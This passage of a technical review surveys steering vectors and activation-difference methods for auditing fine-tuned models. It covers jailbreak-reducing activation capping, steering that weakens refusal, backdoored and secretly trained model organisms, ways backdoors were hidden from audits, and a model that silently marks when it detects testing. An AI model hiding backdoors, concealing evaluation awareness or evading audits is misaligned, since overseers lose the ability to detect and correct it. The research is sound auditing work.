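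They call this persona drift, but the content of the latest user message accounted for 53–77% of the variance in where the next response fell on the axis. It accounted for only about 10% of the variance in the change from the previous response. The monitor may therefore be tracking the latest message more than a lasting change in the model.

The reading is a useful but imprecise warning of harmful behavior. Lu and colleagues assigned the model a role, asked it an unrelated question, and then made a harmful request. The position of the first response correlated with the rate of harmful answers to the request at 0.39–0.52, which explains about 15–27% of the variance. Harmful answers rarely followed responses near the Assistant end. Further away, the rate depended heavily on the role. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

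To keep the models near the Assistant, they used activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

If v has length one, this raises the component along v to at least τ. With τ = 5, an activation with component 3 has 2v added to it, and one with component 7 is unchanged. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the values in their role-playing data. They say this is roughly the Assistant's average value. That is hard to reconcile with the Assistant's place at the far end of the axis, unless they counted percentiles down from that end.

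Capping had to cover several layers to work well. The best setting applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, and cut harmful responses to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. Lu and colleagues chose this setting from many using the same tests on which they report its results, so the figure may be somewhat optimistic.

They also replayed conversations that had gone wrong. In one, a user came to believe they were uncovering a new theory of AI consciousness. Without capping, Qwen encouraged the belief even after the user mentioned that their family was worried. With capping, it responded more cautiously and nudged the user towards healthier behavior. The replay reused messages the user had written in reply to the uncapped model, so it can't show how the user would have responded to the more cautious answers.

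## When steering fails, and what its success shows

A steering vector that makes a behavior more likely on average can still make it less likely on some inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on each input separately in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* and found that this is common.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues applied contrastive activation addition to 40 datasets of two-option questions, using Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. They measured how strongly a model leans towards the answer that shows the behavior, y⁺, over the other answer, y⁻:

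m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

They computed m at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line, whose slope is the steerability. An input is anti-steerable if its slope is negative, meaning that adding the vector makes the behavior less likely. In several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable.

The approximation αW_U J v for the effect of a small steering vector shows how the same vector v can have opposite effects on different prompts. If we ignore the final normalization, the logit difference between the two answers has a slope in α of about (w⁺ − w⁻) · J v, where w⁺ and w⁻ are the answers' rows of W_U. The Jacobian J of the later layers depends on the prompt, so the sign of the slope can too.

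Tan and colleagues traced part of the variation to the answer format. Suppose a vector raises the target answer's lead by 1 on every question, but also raises A relative to B by 2. The target's lead then grows by 3 when the target is A and shrinks by 1 when it is B, so half of the inputs are anti-steerable even though the average effect is positive. The actual vectors were biased toward particular letters, or toward "Yes" over "No", even though each option was the target equally often in the training pairs. The preferred letter differed between datasets, and in many datasets most of the variation remained unexplained.

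Tan and colleagues also tested vectors on prompts unlike those they came from, by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. The vectors usually still worked, but less well, particularly in Qwen. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the added instructions. This is a drawback because people mostly steer a model to get behavior it wouldn't otherwise show.

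### What predicts whether a vector will work

Similar datasets tended to be steerable in both models, which suggests that the cause may lie in the training pairs. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 datasets. They computed each steering vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions. About a third of all inputs were anti-steerable, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

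Their first predictor is directional agreement. This is the average cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference and the steering vector, which is the mean of those differences. Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. Braun's longer thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reports that both rank correlations are statistically significant.

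The differences agree only modestly even in the most steerable datasets, where a typical difference is about twice as long as the steering vector. In the least steerable datasets, it is more than four times as long. If all the differences have length L, the length of their mean, the steering vector, is L times their average cosine similarity with it. A ratio of 2 therefore corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.5, and a ratio of 4 to 0.25. More data would not help much, because most vectors had nearly stopped changing by 150 pairs. Even in a poorly steerable dataset, the differences have a shared component, but it is small compared with the rest of each difference.

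These lengths also make the correlation with effect size harder to interpret. The thesis adds each vector at strength 1 without rescaling it, so a dataset whose differences point in less consistent directions gets a shorter vector and, all else equal, a smaller effect. A user could compensate by raising the strength. The correlation with anti-steerable inputs is better evidence, because lengthening a vector doesn't change the sign of its effect as long as the effect stays roughly linear.

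Another result in the thesis suggests that high agreement is not enough for effective steering. Braun compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. Adding instructions for and against the behavior raised the agreement between differences considerably, but no type of prompt clearly steered better than the others. A likely reason is that every pair then contains the same two contrasting instructions, so whatever separates those instructions appears in every difference, whether or not it relates to the behavior.

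The second predictor is how well the two sets of activations separate along the steering direction. The thesis projects all activations onto the line through the two means and computes

d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √(½(var⁺ + var⁻))

which is the distance between the means in units of the typical spread. Datasets with a high d′ were more steerable and had fewer anti-steerable inputs. In the less steerable datasets the two sets overlapped along this line, but linear classifiers found other directions along which they barely overlapped or didn't overlap at all. That sounds like evidence that the behavior has a clean direction which the mean difference misses. But the classifiers had only 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each, and were evaluated on the same activations they were fitted to. With so few points in so many dimensions, a linear classifier can nearly always separate them perfectly, even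 with random labels.

Braun's results cover one model. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested similar predictors on six models: two sizes each of Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. They used 38 multiple-choice datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety, with half of each for computing the vector and half for testing it. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

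SNR = ‖μ‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻)

where μ is the steering vector and the two traces are the total variances of the two sets of activations. Unlike d′, this counts the variance in every direction, not only along the vector. Over all models, datasets and layers, its correlation with steerability was 0.76, which corresponds to about 58% of the variance. These are the correlations for all four of their measures:

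| Measure | Range over the six models | Controlling for dataset | Controlling for layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Manifold capacity measures how few dimensions a random projection can keep while the two sets remain separable, and intrinsic dimension measures how many dimensions the differences effectively occupy. Removing the average effect of each dataset or each layer shows that the signal-to-noise ratio does more than identify easy datasets or good layers, although its rank correlation drops to 0.56 when dataset is controlled for. Length can be a problem here too, because a longer μ raises both the signal-to-noise ratio and the slope that defines steerability unless the vectors are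 rescaled before use.

Bhattarai and Alhanai tested what the ratio tracks by building artificial activations from one known "true" direction plus a random selection of other directions. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the steering vector matched the true direction, and only −0.33 with the number of other directions active at once. So when a concept has a single direction, a high ratio is a good sign that the mean difference is close to it. The simulation assumes such a direction exists, so it doesn't test whether behaviors like sycophancy have one.

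### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

A user can also get a model to talk about the Golden Gate Bridge by asking it to. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with this kind of prompting and with fine-tuning, for 500 concepts on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The steered model answered ordinary instructions, and a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether it included the concept, addressed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer with a zero on any criterion scores zero.

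One of the methods they tested uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to rebuild activations as sums of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. A language model usually labels each feature based on the texts that activate it. Someone steering towards a concept can then look up a feature with a matching label instead of collecting contrast pairs.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 9B, layer 20 | Average of four model–layer settings |
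|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.637 | 0.602 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained vector) | 0.633 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.177 | 0.191 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe direction | 0.095 | 0.108 | 0.098 |

LoRA fine-tunes a model by training only small additions to its weight matrices. ReFT-r1, introduced by Wu and colleagues, trains one vector per concept so that adding it makes example answers containing the concept more likely. The same vector is also trained to detect the concept. At test time, ReFT-r1 works exactly like the difference in means, by adding a fixed vector at a chosen strength. Its better vector more than doubles the score and roughly matches LoRA in the two settings shown, so the low score of the difference in means is not an inherent limit of adding a vector. Prompting remains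 far ahead on the larger model.

The comparison put the difference in means at a disadvantage because GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers that contained the concept, while the Gemma model itself wrote the answers that didn't, usually in response to different instructions. The resulting vector therefore also includes differences between the two models' writing. The closely matched pairs used in contrastive activation addition would have cancelled those differences. Prompting had an advantage because these models were trained to follow instructions. The benchmark doesn't cover cases where a prompt is unlikely to work, such as when a model refuses a request or might conceal information.

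Wu and colleagues also measured how well each method detects a concept in text. Their results show that a direction can detect a concept well and still be nearly useless for producing it. The linear probe was among the best detectors, with an AUROC of 0.940, but its direction was among the worst for steering. Choosing SAE features by how well they detect a concept raised their AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered their steering score.

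*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) attributes the poor results for SAEs to this mismatch. In Gemma 2, most features either respond to a concept in the input or promote it in the output, and only a few do both. Selecting features by their effect on the output nearly tripled the SAEs' AxBench score. At layer 31 of the 9B model, they beat every other method that works on activations, and at layer 20 they reached 90.7% of the best one's score. The original scores were only 0.14 to 0.19, so the improved ones were still roughly half of what prompting achieved at those layers.

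In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead improved the labels. They matched features of Gemma 2 9B with the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches for each forum. For several forums, steering with these features came close to the LoRA score from AxBench. But these concepts were simple topics with well-matched features, so the results aren't directly comparable with those for AxBench's 500 concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the simpler labels, and still did better than steering overall.

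Jørgensen and Hansen found that steering had mostly caught up with prompting on the rating for including the concept, so steering's remaining deficit must lie mainly in fluency or in addressing the instruction. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model, more useful for research than in a product.

### Side effects

AxBench shows that, for every method that adds a vector, a higher strength made the answers less relevant to the instruction. In the later layers, the concept kept becoming more prominent as strength increased. In the earlier layers, it became more prominent at first and then less, so beyond some strength, further increases reduced both the concept's prominence and the answers' relevance.

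Part of the reason is that steering adds the same vector on every prompt, whether or not it suits the task. Braun's thesis adds the untested hypotheses that later layers handle the unfamiliar activations badly and that the vector is mixed with other features, so changing one property also changes others. Both effects should get worse as steering strength increases. Neither hypothesis implies that all abilities will suffer equally, so one general test is a weak check. Contrastive activation addition barely changed Llama 2's score on a general knowledge test, but a multiple-choice test doesn't measure whether a model's essays have become repetitive. Bhattarai and Alhanai similarly warn that a vector with a high signal-to-noise ratio could still harm fluency, which they didn't measure.

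Fine-tuning a model on unsafe examples from one narrow area, such as insecure code, can make it behave harmfully in unrelated areas, a result known as emergent misalignment. Cao and colleagues found that steering can have the same side effect. They took vectors from models fine-tuned this way and added them to the original Qwen3.5-27B, which without steering almost never gave harmful answers on two benchmarks of harmful requests. With a vector from the insecure-code model, it gave coherent harmful answers in all 16 categories of request. It gave such answers more often overall than the fine-tuned model did, but in only 8 of the categories. Vectors from models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also increased harmful answers, and the effect appeared in several model families, with varying severity.

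The result shows that adding one fixed vector can reproduce much of the effect of harmful fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence of broader misalignment, because both benchmarks consist of harmful requests, and a vector that only weakened the model's tendency to refuse would also raise the score in every category. The experiment also doesn't show that ordinary steering vectors are dangerous, since its vectors came from models fine-tuned on unsafe material.

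There is some evidence that vectors not designed to weaken refusal can still do so. Cao and colleagues cite a study by Xiong and colleagues (2026) in which vectors meant to enforce output formats such as JSON made jailbreaks more successful, and one by Korznikov and colleagues (2025) in which even random vectors weakened refusal. A developer who steers for a harmless purpose should therefore retest refusal with the vector in place.

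### What a successful vector shows about the model

Korznikov's random vectors also raise a problem for interpretability. Researchers often treat successful steering as evidence that the model itself represents the behavior along v. If random vectors can make a model comply with harmful requests, that inference needs more support. Its steps are:

1. Adding αv to the activations makes the model show the behavior.
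2. The vector affects the output only through the later layers and the unembedding matrix, so together these turn v into the behavior.
3. They do so because the model normally represents the behavior along v.
4. Therefore, the model also uses v for this behavior when nobody is steering it.

The first step is an experimental result, and the second follows from the architecture. The third is weak because the later layers produce some output for any vector we add, including vectors they never receive in normal use.

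Suppose that on all the toy model's normal inputs, the second number of the middle activation is 1.0 and only the first number varies. The model then chooses between Paris and Rome entirely by the first number. If we steer the activation (0.5, 1.0) with v = (0, 1) at strength 2, the final activation becomes (2.0, 3.0), the logits for Paris and Rome become 4 and 6, and the probability of Rome rises from 12% to 88%. Steering along v works well even though the model's normal inputs never differ in that direction.

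Large vectors, such as the shifts of 15 standard deviations in inference-time intervention, make this kind of error more likely, because later layers may respond to them very differently than to ordinary activations. Steering could even change the behavior by disrupting something else. For example, a model that stops refusing may have received a signal to comply, or it may have lost the ability to recognize a harmful request.

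Different vectors can also steer the same behavior about equally well. In Braun's thesis, this was true of vectors built from different types of training prompt, though their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. These directions can't each be the model's only representation of the behavior, so successful steering doesn't show that a vector is. The vectors may still share a component that causes the steering effect. If two unit vectors share a component and are otherwise perpendicular, a cosine of 0.07 means that the component has a length of √0.07, or about 0.26, in each. Most of either vector would then be irrelevant to the behavior.

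Three further tests can strengthen the inference. The first compares v with random vectors of the same length, added at the same layer and positions. If they change the behavior as much as v does, the effect isn't specific to v. Inference-time intervention passed a version of this test, since a random direction hardly improved LLaMA-7B's score. However, the method scales each shift by the natural spread of activations along its direction, so the random shifts may have been shorter. Random directions are also an easy comparison for v to beat, because they tend to miss the few directions along which activations vary most. A harder comparison reverses the sign of a random half of the training differences before averaging them, then rescales the result to the length of v. This vector comes from the same texts but no longer points consistently towards the behavior.

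The next test uses unsteered runs. If the model represents the behavior along v, the component h · v should be higher when the behavior is present, and adding αv should work at strengths that keep this component within its normal range. The measure d′ helps here because it compares the gap between activations with and without the behavior to their natural spread. If v is a plain mean difference, a strength of 1 moves the average activation without the behavior exactly to the average activation with it. That is a reasonable distance along v, but a given activation's other components don't change, so the result may still be one the model never produces. This test also can't show whether the model uses the component or whether the component only correlates with the behavior. Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that their own measures may likewise describe the geometry of the activations without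 describing anything the model computes with.

The most direct test of whether the model uses v is to remove it. We replace the activation's component along v with its average over many inputs and check whether the behavior disappears in runs where it would normally occur. In the toy example this changes nothing, because the second number is always at its average, so we correctly reject v = (0, 1). If we set the component to zero instead, the output would change and we would wrongly conclude that the model was using it to tell inputs apart. Removal also needs a control, because a model that loses its fluency along with the behavior is just broken. Removing a random direction with similar natural variance should have much less effect.

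If v passes all three tests, we have good evidence that the model uses it for this behavior on these inputs. The model may not use it for other behaviors or on other inputs. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the J-lens vector for Spanish to name a passage's language but not to continue the passage.

We can conclude even less when a vector fails to steer the model. The model may represent the behavior along a direction the training pairs didn't isolate, along several directions that depend on context, or at an earlier layer than the one we changed.

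## The three methods applied to one object: the difference between a model and its fine-tuned copy

Writing contrast pairs requires knowing which behavior to look for. With a fine-tuned model, we can get a contrast without that knowledge by running the model and the original on the same text and subtracting one activation from the other. The difference reflects whatever the training changed. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens, a patchscope and steering to this difference, a combination they call the Activation Difference Lens.

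They tested it on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known unusual property so they can check whether a method finds it. But the test is only informative if the property is about as hard to find as one that a model picked up in ordinary training.

### Computing the difference and reading it in three ways

At layer l and token position j, the activation difference is

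δ_(l,j) = h_ft,(l,j) − h_base,(l,j)

where h_ft comes from the fine-tuned model and h_base from the original. Minder and colleagues computed it at the middle layer for the first five tokens of 10,000 texts from a pretraining corpus, then averaged over the texts at each position. This gives five vectors. The texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, so effects specific to one text largely average out, leaving a shift that the fine-tuned model makes on almost any input. It also means that a decoder can't find the training topic by reconstructing the source text, which was a problem in tests of activation oracles.

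The logit lens applies the final normalization and W_U to each averaged difference δ. The patchscope runs the fine-tuned model on a token identity prompt and replaces the activation at the final "?" with λδ. The factor λ matters because δ can be much shorter than the full activations that later layers normally receive. To choose λ, Minder and colleagues first rescale δ to the average length of the fine-tuned model's activations at that layer. They then try 30 factors from 0.5 to 200 and have GPT-5 mini pick the one that gives the largest set of tokens with related meanings. This choice is noisy, since when three language models chose separately, their factors correlated at only 0.46 to 0.65.

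Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that the choice of tokens in the identity prompt had little effect. It mattered a lot with activation differences, though, and tokens from the prompt often showed up in the results. Minder and colleagues therefore use three prompts and keep only tokens that rank in the top 16,384 for all three.

For steering, they add αδ at every token position while the fine-tuned model answers ordinary chat requests. The fine-tuned model's activations already contain the shift, so steering exaggerates it. They use binary search to find the highest strength α at which GPT-5 nano still judges at least 8 of 10 answers coherent. They repeat the search with two more prompts and average the three results.

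### What it means to normalize a difference

The logit lens already assumes that W_U can decode a middle layer. Applying it to a difference adds another assumption, because the final normalization was made for full activations. Suppose it divides a vector by its root mean square r, and ignore the learned weights. The true change in the lens's logits from the base model to the fine-tuned model is then

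W_U (h_ft / r_ft − h_base / r_base) = W_U δ / r_ft + (1/r_ft − 1/r_base) W_U h_base

while the lens applied to the difference computes W_U δ / r_δ. If fine-tuning leaves the size of the activation unchanged, the last term is zero and both calculations rank the tokens in the same order. If the size changes, the true change also includes a rescaling of the base model's own logits, which the reading of δ leaves out.

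Normalization can badly exaggerate the probabilities even when the ranking is right. Suppose fine-tuning moves the toy model's middle activation from (0.5, 1.0) to (0.6, 1.0), so that δ is (0.1, 0). Decoding δ without normalization gives Paris 39%, Rome 32% and "blue" 29%, close to an even split, as we would expect for such a small change. Normalizing stretches δ to (1.41, 0) and raises Paris to 93%. A difference of (0.001, 0) would give the same reading. So the logit lens can show which tokens a difference favors, but not whether the difference is large enough to matter.

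A patchscope with a calibrated λ has a similar problem, because the calibration removes the difference vector's original length by design. In steering, searching for the highest strength at which the output stays coherent also removes it. All three readings therefore describe the direction of the change but not its size, which has to be measured separately.

### Results on 33 model organisms

The study covered seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen lines. Twenty of the 33 organisms learned false facts from synthetic documents, for instance that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for cakes. The training set for each was typically 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens. Six others were fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports, and showed emergent misalignment. Another six played Taboo with a secret word. The last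 was fine-tuned only on sequences of numbers but acquired a preference for cats, an effect known as subliminal learning.

GPT-5 mini was given a description of the training and judged how many of each method's top 20 tokens were relevant to it. At the best of the five positions, 20% to 80% of the patchscope's tokens were relevant, depending on the organism type and model. The logit lens showed the same trends less strongly. For the Qwen 2.5 7B organism with a preference for cats, the patchscope's top ten tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although 95% of the probability went to an arrow that only continued the prompt's pattern.

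The target model is the fine-tuned one, so it could have supplied these words from its own weights. To control for this, Minder and colleagues also decoded the average activations of the base model and of the fine-tuned model. Both gave far fewer relevant tokens than the difference did. The result held with two other language models as judges, although the three gave different counts of relevant tokens.

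When they steered the model that believed the cake facts and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a method for baking cakes. To measure this effect more generally, they used an embedding model to convert the answers and the training data into vectors, then computed cosine similarities. Steered answers were much more similar to the training data than unsteered ones. They left the cat-loving model out of this comparison because its training data consisted only of numbers.

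The best layer depends on the method. In tests on Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, the share of relevant tokens increased with depth and was highest at the last layer. Steering worked best at the middle layer and got worse at later layers.

To test whether the readings are useful in practice, Minder and colleagues gave them to an AI agent and asked it to work out what the model had been trained on. The agent saw the top tokens from both decoding methods, and steered and unsteered answers to 20 prompts. Some versions could also question the base and fine-tuned models. Agents without the readings got ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts. A language model graded each agent's description from 1 to 5, where 2 typically meant getting the broad topic right and 4 or 5 required specifics.

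| Agent | Readings | Questions allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Yes | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| GPT-5 | No | 50 | 39% | 1% |
| GPT-5 Chat | Yes | 5 | 97% | 60% |
| GPT-5 Chat | Yes | 0 | 94% | 39% |
| GPT-5 Chat | No | 50 | 12% | 6% |

The readings clearly help, even compared with an agent that can ask 50 questions. But the claim that they make GPT-5 more than 30 times better at finding details depends on the 1% figure. That figure can't be a share of 33 organisms, since one organism would be 3%. With GPT-5 Chat, the ratio is 10. The two agents' scores also aren't directly comparable, because GPT-5's are averages over five runs and GPT-5 Chat's come from one. The agents received all three kinds of reading together, so their grades don't show how much each method contributed.

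The agents without readings did well on the Taboo models, which reveal that they are playing a guessing game. Differences between the seven models were mostly too uncertain to interpret. Grades were somewhat lower with Gemma 2 9B, but the study tested it only on Taboo, so this is weak evidence about Gemma models in general. The most informative token position varied between models and organisms.

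### Why the difference reveals the topic

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing "cakes" all the time, without waiting for the text to mention them. To test this, they ran both models on the same text and replaced the fine-tuned activation's component along δ with the base model's:

h_new = P h_base + (I − P) h_ft, where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

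For example, if δ points along the first of two coordinates, and if the fine-tuned activation is (3, 1) and the base activation is (1, 2), then the new activation is (1, 1).

In Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, this replacement made the fine-tuned model worse at predicting its training documents. Replacing the component along other directions had much less effect, even though each was the difference between the base model's activations at two random positions, which is a stricter comparison than a random vector. So the model uses the direction read with the three methods, at least on its training data.

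If the shift is overfitting, removing it should also improve predictions on ordinary text. It did in Qwen and Llama. In Gemma it made predictions slightly worse, but so did replacing the other directions. Minder and colleagues think fine-tuning had moved Gemma's activations so far from the original model's that any replacement made predictions somewhat worse. The evidence for overfitting is good for Qwen and Llama but inconclusive for Gemma.

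### Mixing in ordinary text

If uniform training data causes the shift, more varied data should weaken it. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 synthetic documents and added up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. Adding one web text for every ten documents made the traces much weaker. With equal numbers of each, no agent averaged above grade 2. With twice as many web texts as documents, steered answers were barely more similar to the training documents than unsteered ones, although the patchscope output for Qwen3 1.7B still included some relevant tokens.

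Part of this reduction may come from weaker learning. In Llama 3.2 1B, the traces vanished with the smallest amount of web text, but the model also learned the false facts less well. This trade-off was much weaker in Qwen and Gemma. For emergent misalignment, mixing in ordinary chat data weakened the traces without removing the misalignment. The agent with readings still did better than the strongest agent without them.

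Broader training left weaker traces. Minder and colleagues found little or nothing in the readings when they compared pretrained Qwen and Llama models with their developers' chat versions. But the readings could have missed a large change in how the models answer, because chat training has no single topic for a list of tokens to name, and the researchers had to use another chat dataset in place of the unknown training data. In a separate test, the agent compared pretrained models with chat models that had also learned false facts. It found the facts about as well as when it compared the chat models with and without them. So a short, narrow round of training can be detected despite the much larger change made by chat training.

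They also tested three vision-language models fine-tuned on food, biomedical and satellite images. The traces were faint, but an agent with only the readings still did better than one that could ask 50 questions but had no readings. The method might be of some use for auditing a specialized commercial model, though much less than for a typical model organism.

### How the training method changes the difficulty

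Later work examined whether model organisms make interpretability methods look better than they are. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, such as secret geopolitical loyalties, and trained them not to confess when asked. They then had an AI agent investigate the models with various tools. The most effective tools used other language models to generate diverse prompts and didn't read activations. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of the behavior. This matters for the earlier results because most of the organisms used to test the Activation Difference Lens were trained on synthetic documents.

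A model might also be easier to audit because it shows its behavior more often. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues point out that AuditBench didn't explicitly control for this. They made 61 model organisms from OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B with three harmless quirks: believing false cake-baking facts, favoring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military contexts. For each quirk, they adjusted the training so that models trained with different methods showed it about equally often, in most cases within 6 percentage points of a reference model.

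The training methods included synthetic documents, demonstrations and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Each method had one version with only quirk-related data and another that added an equal amount of unrelated data. A more realistic version, called integrated training, repeated the DPO stage of OLMo's original training with some of the data changed to fit the quirk.

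They read activation differences with the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, used them for steering, and gave them to activation oracles, but did not test a patchscope. Results varied widely between training methods, and the ranking of the methods changed from quirk to quirk. On both base models, the integrated models were among the hardest to interpret with oracles and steering, although the logit lens did comparatively well on the integrated model that favored Italian food. The two lenses gave similar results, partly because each score came from the best of three layers, and the lenses are identical at the last one.

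The hardest organisms came from distillation. Szablewski and colleagues trained a clean model on the answers of a model that already had the quirk, always pairing OLMo with Gemma so that teacher and student had different base models. These are the average accuracies of an investigator that had to identify the quirk from the oracles' answers:

| Organisms | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All directly trained organisms | 41.1% |
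| Integrated DPO | 10.8% |
| All distilled students | 16.3% |
| Students of demonstration-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of ordinary DPO teachers | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated DPO teachers | 4.8% |

They suggest that direct training leaves traces of its data's artificial style, whereas a student is exposed to the quirk only through its teacher's ordinary answers. The experiment shows that two models can exhibit a quirk about equally often but differ greatly in how easy it is to find, though it doesn't isolate style as the cause of that difference.

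Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect here. In eight comparisons on OLMo, it clearly lowered the oracles' accuracy twice, clearly raised it twice and made little difference four times. Minder and colleagues had found a strong reduction with much less added text. One possible reason for the difference is that Minder and colleagues kept the number of quirk-related documents fixed, so some of their mixed models learned the facts less well, whereas Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training to keep the quirk equally frequent. The methods also differ, as the new result is clearest for oracles, while there was too little steering data for a conclusion and the usable logit-lens comparisons tended to show lower scores after mixing.

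The choice of training data and base model mattered too. Submarine models trained on synthetic data were harder to interpret than those trained on data from existing sources, even though both had the same quirk at the same frequency. The ranking of training methods was similar on OLMo and Gemma for Italian food but different for the cake facts. Shuffling the order of the training data changed the results much less, though the researchers checked this only for the cake facts. A high score on one organism may therefore depend as much on how its developers made it as on the method under test. Since the models have only about a billion parameters and the quirks are harmless, it is unclear how large these effects would be for deception in a frontier model.

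### Backdoors that leave no trace on ordinary text

The Activation Difference Lens measures a shift on unrelated text, so it could miss a behavior that appears only after a trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested this on versions of Qwen3.5-4B with backdoors, hidden behaviors that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. The behaviors included giving a fixed reply, working a topic into normal answers and complying with harmful requests. Each method produced ranked lists of tokens, and its score was the rank of a word that named the hidden behavior. An auditor wouldn't know this word in advance, so the score can be used to compare methods but not to detect backdoors.

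They replaced the logit lens with the Jacobian lens. This seems a natural fit for activation differences, because a Jacobian describes the effect of a small change. They also tried a refinement by Ayonrinde and Lindsey called the J++-lens. It sorts activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and combines the averages:

J⁺⁺ = w_1 J_1 + … + w_8 J_8

The weights are fitted so that the lens recovers known intermediate steps on labelled questions. Clusters that give incoherent readings get small or negative weights.

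When applied to activation differences, both lenses moved the target word up the list for the fixed-reply and topic backdoors, but not for compliance with harmful requests. The J++-lens helped much more with a method that compares the two models' weights. This method finds the main directions that fine-tuning added to what each layer writes, and decodes them into tokens. With the J++-lens, the method put a target word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings and was the best or joint-best method in 10.

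On the unmodified backdoors, simply comparing the two models' output probabilities on ordinary text worked as well as any other method, including reading activations. Petrowitsch and colleagues then trained versions with a penalty for differing from the base model on prompts without the trigger. Activation differences and output probabilities can find a backdoor only if it affects ordinary text, and the target word fell far down the lists for both. The weight comparison with the J++-lens was mostly unaffected.

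The weight comparison can be evaded in a different way, by reordering a layer's hidden units along with their connections. This leaves the model's behavior unchanged but makes its weights hard to compare with the original's. The reordering hid the backdoor from the weight comparison, but activation differences still revealed it. No single method detected the backdoor under both kinds of evasion.

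The study also included control models trained on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Two apparent detections turned out to be false. In one, a weight-based search ranked the trigger just as high in the control, so the search had found text the model saw in training rather than a backdoor. Comparing only with the base model, as Minder and colleagues did, can't distinguish the two. All these results come from one model, so they don't show whether the J++-lens would help as much in Llama or Gemma.

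Averaging over many texts also removes information about any single response. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) studies a property that changes from prompt to prompt. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol "§" to its answer whenever it recognized that it was being tested, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from activations that preceded it, using ten linear probes, 22 scores based on the Jacobian lens, and activation oracles. These methods read full activations rather than differences, and they were fitted on the base model, so the fitting didn't cover the symbol's meaning. None consistently beat chance, although the model relied on cues as obvious as exam-style questions.

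## How results are compared across model families

Most experiments with lenses, patchscopes and steering vectors cover only a few models, so researchers repeat them on other model families to see whether the results hold. But the same layer number, token rank or steering strength can mean different things in two models, so an apparent difference between families may come from the units of measurement.

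### Depth, rank and strength

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested steering methods on up to 36 open models and listed their dimensions. For five of these models, the table adds the relative depth of layer 20 and the share of the vocabulary that 100 tokens make up:

| Model | Layers | Depth of layer 20 | Vocabulary | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 63% | 32,000 | 0.31% |
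| Llama 2 70B | 80 | 25% | 32,000 | 0.31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 63% | 128,256 | 0.08% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28 | 71% | 152,064 | 0.07% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 48% | 256,128 | 0.04% |

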